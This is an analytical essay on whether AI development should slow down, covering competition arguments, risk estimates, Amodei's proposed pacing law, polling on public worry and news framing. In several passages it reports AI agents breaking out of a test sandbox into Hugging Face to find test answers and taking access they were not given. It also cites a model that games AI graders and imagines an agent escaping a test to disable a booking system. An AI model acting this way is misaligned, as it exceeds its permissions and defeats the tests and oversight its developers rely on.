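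These launches show how little Anthropic can slow down without falling behind. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that Fable 5.2 led a widely used index of model ability only at its most expensive setting, and tied with its rivals one setting down. The launches don't show that rivals took advantage of Anthropic's restraint, because their developers must have trained the models well before November, and Anthropic released two of its own that month. If the delay sets Anthropic back, the effect will appear in the models of 2027.

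He also thought GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned", because it seemed very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one critic's impression, but it is the kind of evidence needed to support the competition argument, which works only if the developers who would take the lead are less careful.

### The danger is overstated

If AI poses little catastrophic risk, the race to build it is ordinary competition, which benefits customers. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most careful version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI will be important, but compare it with electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise around it.

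Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its power, meaning what people and institutions let it do. A hospital won't hand its patients to a new system just because it scored well on a test. In their view, AI will have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with dangerous ones, which gives people time to notice faults. Companies can also limit an AI's permissions, monitor it and keep a way to shut it down, as they already do with other software. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative.

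They also argue that slowing down or restricting AI could do harm. Rules that let only a few trusted companies build powerful models would concentrate power, and a fault in one company's model could then affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the things AI might be used to attack. For example, a government worried about biological weapons could improve disease surveillance, which would help whether the weapon came from an AI user or a trained biologist.

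The incidents of 2026 count against part of this argument. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and took power it had not given them, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. Caution among hospitals and banks does not protect against a model that is dangerous inside its developer's own network. If AI also speeds up AI research, the slow reorganisation of factories won't hold that research back, because it happens in a few companies that adopt new models immediately.

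But some of the same evidence also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A leaky sandbox, excessive permissions and an alarm that staff dismissed are ordinary security failures with ordinary remedies. The disagreement is about whether those remedies will keep working as models get better at finding ways around them. The events of 2026 don't settle this, although a company that has to fix its sandbox after each escape is relying on the next escape doing little harm.

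*AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) points out that forecasters have no past extinctions to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. This is a strong objection to treating an estimate of 10% as a measurement, but it does not show that the true figure is low. A government that ignores the estimates still has to decide how much caution to require.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who long led AI research at Meta, thinks language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world and that more text and computing power will not take them to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the danger is further away, and safety work on today's models may be wasted. But language models already find software vulnerabilities and write much of the code for their successors, so they could do enormous damage even if they never match humans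 at physical tasks.

LeCun also rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would want power. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans seek dominance because evolution gave them that drive, and that machines have no such history. The standard reply is that a system can seek access and resources because they help with almost any goal. For example, OpenAI's agents apparently broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, which didn't require any desire to dominate.

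### The Trump administration's position

The Trump administration has used both arguments. At the Paris summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That spring the president's tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt", according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

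In September 2026 President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei and others had proposed. His reason, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, was that "whoever wins AI wins". This is a claim about competition, and someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous can still believe it.

The administration's actions suggest that it takes some of the danger seriously, though it refuses to accept a binding limit on speed. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei welcomed an executive order that moved towards a greater role for government in AI. Trump then backed the voluntary September accord and agreed to an incident hotline with China. The administration would have little use for the hotline if it thought catastrophic risk was imaginary.

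### Delay costs lives

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, delaying AI by a year means many people will die who would have lived.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who did most to spread concern about existential risk, considers the question only for people alive today. On that view, he says, building superintelligence is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without it everyone now alive will die anyway.

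In a simple version of his argument, the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it then increases expected lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

This doesn't mean that anyone should accept a 97% risk today, since the risk may fall if people wait. The relevant comparison is between building now and building later. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would save everyone who lived to see it, and that the risk of extinction is now 10%. Waiting a year saves more of today's people than it loses if the new risk, p, satisfies

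0.9925 × (1 − p) > 0.9

which requires p to be below about 9.3%. If safety researchers could make that much progress in a year, even a person who cared only about those now alive should wait. If the risk is 1% to begin with, the same calculation requires a fall to about 0.25%, which is a much taller order. People who think the danger is large therefore have a good reason to wait, and those who think it small have a good reason to hurry.

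Bostrom's fuller models account for the speed of safety progress, the quality of life before and after, and a preference for earlier benefits. In many cases the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

One weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient decides for himself, while a few companies would decide for 8 billion people whose interests differ. Someone aged 85 may have a one in ten chance of dying within a year, so he might sensibly favour speed. A healthy ten-year-old's chance is around one in 10,000, so the child gains from waiting if it lowers the risk of extinction even slightly.

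The answer also changes if future generations count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His two papers are compatible because he considers a different group of people in each. Most parents care whether their grandchildren will exist, so living people probably want something between the two answers.

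### Slowing down before there was anything to study

When thousands of people signed a letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, Amodei thought the idea made little sense. He said in September 2026 that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He added that nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time.

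He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents that pursued its goal just as fanatically could cause a catastrophe. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers now had models whose misbehavior they could learn from.

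This reasonably explains why the same delay can be worth more later. It is also a little convenient, because at every stage someone can say that next year's models will be more informative. In Amodei's favour, he did eventually say the time had come, when his own company was near the front.

The claim that there was little to study in 2023 is too strong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei helped write, already discussed reward hacking, in which an AI system cheats to get a high score. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents were doing this on a much larger scale.

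Governments had plenty to prepare in 2023, even if researchers had little to learn. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the world might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability, with an international authority to inspect the largest projects. Diplomats and lawyers need years to negotiate such a limit and work out how to verify it, and they did not need a dangerous model to begin.

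Amodei argues that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices. He also acknowledges the opposite danger, that people may understand a technology's effects only when it is too late to manage them easily. By June 2026 he worried that policy was at least a year behind AI. Preparing early and leaving binding limits for later would have reduced both dangers.

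### Ways out of the race

If each company individually benefits from rushing, the companies need someone to change the rules for all of them. The more than 1,100 employees who signed the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* therefore had good reason to ask the US government for help. In the two-firm example, if employees persuaded only their own firm to stop rushing, its payoff would fall from 10 to −20.

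Amodei's second essay proposes a law with five parts, which Common Dreams summarised:

- Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Each company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A new model would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before helping to build more advanced ones.
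- Companies would have to meet set safety standards before advancing their models further.

Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants states to still be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with the law. In the two-firm example, a penalty of more than 30 for rushing makes care the better choice. California's fines are far too small to have that effect on a frontier developer.

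The waiting period is the most original part. Suppose the first generation of models that AI builds takes six months, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Then

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

so in principle there is no limit to how many generations could arrive within a year. Shortages of chips would intervene long before that, but the series shows why people fear a runaway. A compulsory wait of 60 days allows at most six generations a year, however fast the AI works, and 90 days allows four. Anthropic's own trial period of 14 days would allow 26, so it does much less to prevent a runaway.

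The rule would need to define a new model carefully. Anthropic's version covers a newly trained model that advances the frontier, so a company under a similar law might try to improve its AI through many small updates that don't individually meet that definition. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait, which might help if the agency could recognise what the company was doing.

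Critics object to the proposal for different reasons. Mowshowitz supports its first three parts but thinks a determined company could meet the risk-assessment requirements without being candid, and asks what would give the testing any force. In a response quoted by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said Amodei had given no thought to controlling the officials who would hold power under the proposal. He also said that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think the proposal is too weak and have a bill to ban superintelligence.

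Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the day of Amodei's second essay. They want safeguards at agreed levels of capability, and also limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

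This proposal goes further than Amodei's plan in one respect, because a model could pass every safety test and still be too intelligent to build. But it puts no number on the limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal. OpenAI also complained that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, which is the problem the two firms in the example face.

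The companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint limit on how fast they improve their products could count as one. Such a limit may be illegal even if the motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had banned its members from bidding competitively and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense that competition itself was the danger.

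Companies may still share safety research, lobby together for regulation and slow down individually. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. He still wants companies to set voluntary standards while Congress deliberates, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. Congress could solve the problem by granting a narrow exemption or imposing the limits itself. Democrats take control of both houses in January and their leaders have called for legislation, but the White House may be unreceptive, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

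An American law would not bind Chinese developers. In September, the governments of Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents to each other, which is useful but does not slow development. A joint limit would require each country to check what the other was training, and Amodei considers verification a serious difficulty.

He also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so that it can't overtake American companies while they slow down. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. That reaction matters under Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula. If chip controls doubled America's lead from 0.1 to 0.2, but the resentment they caused doubled enmity from 0.25 to 0.5, the leader could maintain exactly the same level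 of safety as before.

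## How much the public hears and worries about AI danger

Whether Congress limits the speed of AI development depends partly on how many voters want it to and how strongly they feel. The claim that the public hardly discusses AI's dangers is a poor guide to this because it could mean several things. It could mean that newspapers rarely mention the dangers, that people don't worry about them even when a pollster brings them up, or that people worry but care more about the price of groceries. It could also mean that people talk about the dangers constantly but never get to the decisions that somebody has to make. The claim is more accurate in some of these senses than in others.

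### Volume of coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted how often news articles mention different harms from AI. They gathered links to about 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that used any of 41 AI-related terms. They kept only articles from national news outlets with a usable political bias rating, and could download 42,853 of these, from 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then picked out the articles that reported harms and summarised each harm. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o used those categories to sort the rest.

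GPT-4o found harms in 16,312 articles. The table shows what share of them mentioned each kind. Some articles mentioned several.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
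| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk came fifth of six, but the ranking depends partly on the method. The researchers started with 12 categories and dropped the six that GPT-4o identified least reliably, so other harms might also rank above existential risk. GPT-4o also put about 15% of the hand-sorted examples in a plainly wrong category. Articles about AI helping someone build a biological weapon count under content safety, so the existential category leaves out part of what this debate calls catastrophic risk.

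The existential share comes to about 1,180 articles, or 1 in 36 of those the researchers downloaded. This supports the claim that the danger got little attention as a proportion of AI coverage, at least until late 2024. The claim looks much weaker if it is about the absolute number of articles. If the same rate held across all 1.2 million links, there would have been more than 30,000 such articles in under three years. This is only a rough guess, because the links included company blogs and many of the missing articles were behind paywalls.

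Coverage varied little by region. Outlets in Europe and the Middle East mentioned existential risk in 9% of their articles about harm, the highest share, and African outlets mentioned it least. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

The count ends almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can't measure the coverage in 2026, but a poll gives some idea of how far that coverage reached. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 American adults that finished on 20 September 2026. In the survey, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People probably exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even if only half of the 69% really had, about a third of American adults would have been following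 a story that was eight days old.

### Worry when a pollster asks

Four American polls in 2026 asked about extinction, each in a different way. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll by the magazine The Argument. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covered one that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. Quinnipiac University published the third as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and The Pulse of NH reported the fourth, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

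| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
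| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9 to 13 October | 2,545 adults | How high is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | 33% high |

(The questions are paraphrases.)

Quinnipiac's headline figure was that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Two weeks later, the ABC poll found that only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The gap mostly reflects differences in what the polls asked and how they counted the answers, rather than a change in opinion. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% has good reason to be concerned but wouldn't call the risk high. Quinnipiac's 73% also includes people who were only somewhat concerned. Without them, the figure falls to 38%, and the gap between the polls shrinks from 40 points to 5.

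In Politico's poll, 37% called the risk significant or the outcome almost certain. So three polls in autumn 2026, with quite different questions, all found that 33% to 38% of Americans took the danger of extinction very seriously. Another quarter to a third were uneasy about it. Either headline figure can mislead, because 73% includes many people who were only mildly concerned, and 33% leaves out people who would still want precautions against a moderate risk.

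The Argument's 27% may be lower because "likely" sets a higher bar than "high risk", or because the poll came before the summer's incidents. Separating the two explanations would require asking the same question again.

None of these numbers is a reliable forecast. The 17% who told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity were far more pessimistic than Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10% helped start September's panic. Some had probably thought it through, but others may just have been expressing dislike of AI.

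Americans worried more about other harms. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. More than half saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. When Quinnipiac University asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found more worry about misuse, although most people feared both.

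People reasonably worry more about fraud and faked video, which they have seen plenty of, than about a machine escaping human control, which no one has experienced. So even when a large majority say they are worried about AI, fewer may be worried about loss of control.

An AP-NORC poll does not clearly contradict this, because respondents may have had very different dangers in mind. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), published on 8 October, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half said it about promoting innovation. "Human control" could mean preventing a takeover, or just having a person approve a mortgage. The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought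 the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow.

### Whether worry has grown

Worry about extinction was widespread well before 2026. In July 2023 a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters found that three in four Democrats and Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). It also found that 72% favoured slowing AI down and 8% favoured speeding it up. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants more caution, paid for the poll, and it is easy to agree that something "could eventually" happen. Still, Quinnipiac found a similar figure, 73%, three years later, using wording that was similarly easy to accept.

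Polls that repeat the same question are a safer guide to how opinion has changed. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that the share was 55% by March 2026. In late September it was 53%, which Quinnipiac called little changed. Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years.

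So most of the measured rise came before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a 3-point change could easily be chance in a sample of that size. The panic may have changed what people talked about more than what they thought. It may also have raised fear of extinction without changing answers to these questions, which are about everyday life and society in general.

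Democrats and Republicans may have drifted apart on AI. YouGov (2026) found in late spring that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll that autumn, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans agreed. Between the two polls, President Trump came out against a slowdown, which might explain the drop among Republicans. However, the polls were run by different pollsters and asked different questions, and CBS News reported in September that views on AI did not closely follow party lines. The ABC poll did find a party gap on extinction, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk.

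Americans have not become less worried about AI as more of them use it. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported that the share who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March, while expectations of harm also rose. But a Chapman University survey, described in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. The survey couldn't show whether using AI reduces worry or whether less worried people use it more.

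Many Americans also expect benefits from AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 45% agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 35% agreed that it would make life worse. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally.

A 17-country KPMG study published in February 2023 found that 71% of people thought AI regulation was necessary, Axios reported. Confidence in governments to regulate it ranged from 86% in China and 70% in India to 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. The study came out only a few months after ChatGPT, so worry in some form was already international. But people can want regulation without fearing extinction. They might be concerned about privacy or job losses, as most news coverage at the time would have suggested.

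### Salience in the 2026 midterms

Most voters who think AI is likely to end humanity do not name it as one of their top two political issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, but only 6% named AI as a top-two issue. Jain reported that 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and included AI.

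This also means only around a third of the voters who ranked AI highly expected it to cause extinction. The fraction is uncertain because it comes from small, rounded numbers, but it suggests that most of these voters cared about AI for some other reason, such as jobs.

The poll came before the summer's incidents, so AI may have mattered to more voters by the election on 3 November, but it was still not near the top of their concerns. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report published five days before the vote, found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, most chose the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). The CBS exit poll put the same two issues first, and CBS News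 (2026) discussed AI and data centres under "emerging issues".

Data centres, the enormous buildings full of computers on which AI runs, brought AI into local politics. They were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But voters could name many major factors, and roughly nine in ten named government corruption, with about as many naming the cost of living.

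Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures limiting data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The measures included a complete ban on data centre construction in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. The count is slightly too high because it includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. Several Democrats, including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, made data centres a main issue in their campaigns.

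The survey researchers who wrote the Talking Points Memo article had asked 1,000 adults about data centres in August. Of these, 65% opposed having one in their community. The researchers then invited people to explain their opposition in their own words:

- 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage, such as the use of scarce water.
- 15% mentioned noise or other effects on their quality of life.
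- 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry.
- 10% mentioned higher utility bills.

Some of the 13% who cited distrust may have been thinking about catastrophic risk. One wanted AI proven safe before anyone deployed it on a massive scale. Even if all of them were thinking about catastrophic risk, fewer than half as many people cited distrust as mentioned the environment.

Voters could also use a ballot measure on data centres to vote against AI itself. CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* instead described fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels". The reasons people gave in the August survey mostly support that view. A general dislike of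 AI probably made people more willing to believe the complaints about water and noise, but there is little sign that they were voting about loss of control.

Job losses also worried people more than extinction did, though it is harder to tell how much they affected votes. Quinnipiac found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that only 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. Most people seem to expect the harm to fall on someone else. A data centre near home is much easier to take personally, which may be why data centres influenced the elections more visibly than job losses or extinction did.

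Voters who cared about AI had no obvious party to choose. In the ABC poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 19% the Republicans, and 49% neither. Someone could be seriously worried about AI and still vote based on petrol prices, because they think their vote might at least affect those.

### Depth of the debate

One sign of how deep the debate goes is whether people ask if the most dangerous systems should be built at all, or only how to build them safely. In autumn 2023, Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* criticized public debate for covering only how to control superintelligence and ignoring whether anyone wanted it. The article reported a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans, again for the AI Policy Institute, in which 63% of voters said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. Many people evidently had a view, or could form one on the spot, though politicians were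 not yet raising the question.

By September 2026, Bernie Sanders wanted a ban, while President Trump opposed even a slowdown. When Quinnipiac offered people four policies on the pace of AI development, 47% preferred to slow down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know.

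But many of these opinions look unsettled. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. About a third therefore had no opinion or gave no answer, even though the poll took place in the same month as the companies' announcements and most respondents said they were following the news.

People also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. CBS found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down and also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The country can do both only if its lead is large enough or China slows down too. When Reuters/Ipsos asked which mattered more, 73% chose developing AI "safely and responsibly" and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Almost nobody is against responsibility, so this wording makes the choice sound easier than it is. It would be better to ask people whether they would accept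 a specific delay that might shrink the lead by a stated amount.

People's answers about who should oversee AI are just as unsettled. In Fox's December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Many respondents had probably never considered the question before they were polled and disliked every available answer, though some may have changed their minds in the nine months between the polls.

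This is a low level of understanding on which to base a law, but it isn't unusual. Few voters could explain how a nuclear regulator sets its limits either. They can reasonably leave the technical details to specialists if they trust somebody to choose the specialists, but about half trust neither party on AI.

### When the claim was true

At least from 2023 onwards, the claim that AI's dangers received little attention poorly described what Americans would say if asked. Rethink Priorities (2023) was already polling 2,444 adults about the risk of extinction on 14 April 2023, five days before David Krueger called for more public discussion. By July, three in four voters accepted that AI might threaten human existence. But at the start of that year, a call to slow AI down "wasn't exactly mainstream", according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Krueger was therefore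 right that public debate was lacking, although much of the public would probably have agreed with him about the danger.

Measured by the amount of coverage, the claim that AI's dangers are little discussed stopped being true in spring 2023, when the open letters made the risk of human extinction international news. It became partly true again in relative terms, because existential risk made up a small share of coverage up to October 2024. By September 2026 the claim was clearly false in the United States.

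The claim still held for salience in November 2026, since there is little evidence that many people voted because they worried about losing control of AI. On depth, it had become about half true. The country was by then debating whether to slow down, but a voter who wanted to know how long a delay should last, who should enforce it or what its downsides might be would have learned little from most polls, and perhaps not much more from the candidates.

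## How the news media frame AI danger

Few voters read safety frameworks or technical reports, so what they know about AI's dangers depends heavily on which stories editors run and how reporters tell them. Media researchers distinguish these two influences as agenda-setting, which makes a subject seem important through frequent and prominent coverage, and framing, which sets the angle from which readers see it.

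*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) uses the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing. Under this definition, reporters frame an event, even when they write nothing false, by making some aspects of it stand out in a way that favours a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who did wrong and what should happen next.

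### One accident, three reports

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a developer called Larch and shuts down a ferry company's booking system for six hours. Nobody gets hurt, and Larch postpones the launch of its next model. Three reporters describe the accident accurately.

| Frame | Opening of the report | Questions a reader might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Business race | Larch delayed its new model on Tuesday, giving its main rival a chance to take the lead. | Can Larch catch up? Should I sell my shares? |
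| Science-fiction menace | A rogue AI broke out of its laboratory on Tuesday and paralysed a ferry line. | Did it want to hurt people? Could anyone stop a cleverer one? |
| Public-safety failure | Larch tested a hacking agent on Tuesday without a working alarm, stranding 4,000 passengers. | Who approved the test? Does anybody inspect these companies? |

The public-safety report is the most useful to a voter, because its questions can be answered and a legislature can act on the answers. It may also make the problem look easier than it is, since a working alarm won't help against an agent that has learned not to trigger it. The science-fiction report is silly about the agent's motives, but it does bring up what a more capable agent could do. The business report might explain why Larch was in such a hurry.

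Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, warn that describing AI as if it were a person can deflect questions about responsibility from the people who made it. The word "rogue" does this by suggesting that the agent betrayed a blameless employer. But reporters can also understate what an AI did on its own. A report that blamed the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face only on a "software fault" would have hidden the most worrying part, which is that the agents worked out for themselves where the test answers might be.

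Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, note that readers rarely just adopt the media's frames, and that education, values and personal experience also affect what they think. For example, few articles about AI's harms mentioned extinction, yet most American voters already accepted in 2023 that AI might threaten humanity. Many of them had presumably come across the idea in a film.

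People with a stake in an issue compete to establish their own frame. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, recount how the recycling industry once struggled with the term "resource recovery", which lumped recycling together with burning rubbish. Its supporters began to say "resource recovery and recycling" instead, which made the advantages of recycling easier to see, and the industry grew rapidly. Anthis and his colleagues also analysed newspaper articles and social media posts, interviewed AI professionals, and identified whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of the main framing contests. Amodei's word "pacing" belongs to that contest because it implies continuing towards a goal, while "pause" suggests stopping.

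### The complaint that companies lead the coverage

Critics make two complaints about press coverage of AI that seem to conflict. The first is that reporters rely on company sources and treat AI as business news. Rasmus Nielsen of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism makes this case in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He cites a 2018 study of British news, in which nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found much the same, with very few critical voices in the established media.

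Chuan and colleagues sampled 399 articles published between January 2009 and September 2018 in five American newspapers, *USA Today*, *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Post* and *The Washington Post*, and trained three graduate students to classify them. Business was the main topic of about 35% of the articles, more than any other topic. People from companies were sources in 64.7% of the articles, and scientists in 29.1%.

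Readers heard less about danger when an article took a business angle. Of the 143 articles mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 mentioned only risks. Of the 34 articles mainly about threats, 13 mentioned only risks and none mentioned only benefits, as one would expect.

Vicsek and colleagues examined whether the people a reporter quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers as well as companies, since researchers may favor their own inventions as much as companies favor the products they sell. Three graduate students classified 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

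| People quoted | Articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This difference is very large, but quoting people with a stake in AI may not be the cause. An article's subject may determine both its sources and its tone. A reporter writing about a clever new product naturally calls its inventor, while one writing about a wrongful arrest calls a lawyer. The newspaper also matters, since *The Wall Street Journal* supplied almost half of the articles and was by far the most positive of the three. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare articles about the same event that quoted different people.

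The study appeared in 2026, but the articles it examined date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The three newspapers treated AI as an everyday technology that often disappointed. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned massive job losses. Readers who relied on these newspapers would have been poorly prepared for the following year's arguments about AI.

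Other findings suggest that the press does more than repeat company publicity. Most of the articles in Vicsek and colleagues' sample avoided grand promises, and statements that AI had fallen short of expectations were more common than hype. Nguyen and Hekman examined 3,098 articles published from January 2010 to May 2021 in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. A computer program sorted the articles into 14 groups by the words they used. The groups about economic matters held 704 articles, less than a quarter of the total. Articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and the general tone became more critical.

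That criticism had little to do with catastrophe. Nguyen and Hekman searched for references to bias, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation, and found at least one of them in more than half of the articles. They did not search for loss of control, so their study can't show how often it came up. Grouping articles by vocabulary also identifies their topics better than their angles. A reporter who praised a factory robot's speed and one who regretted the jobs it replaced could use many of the same words.

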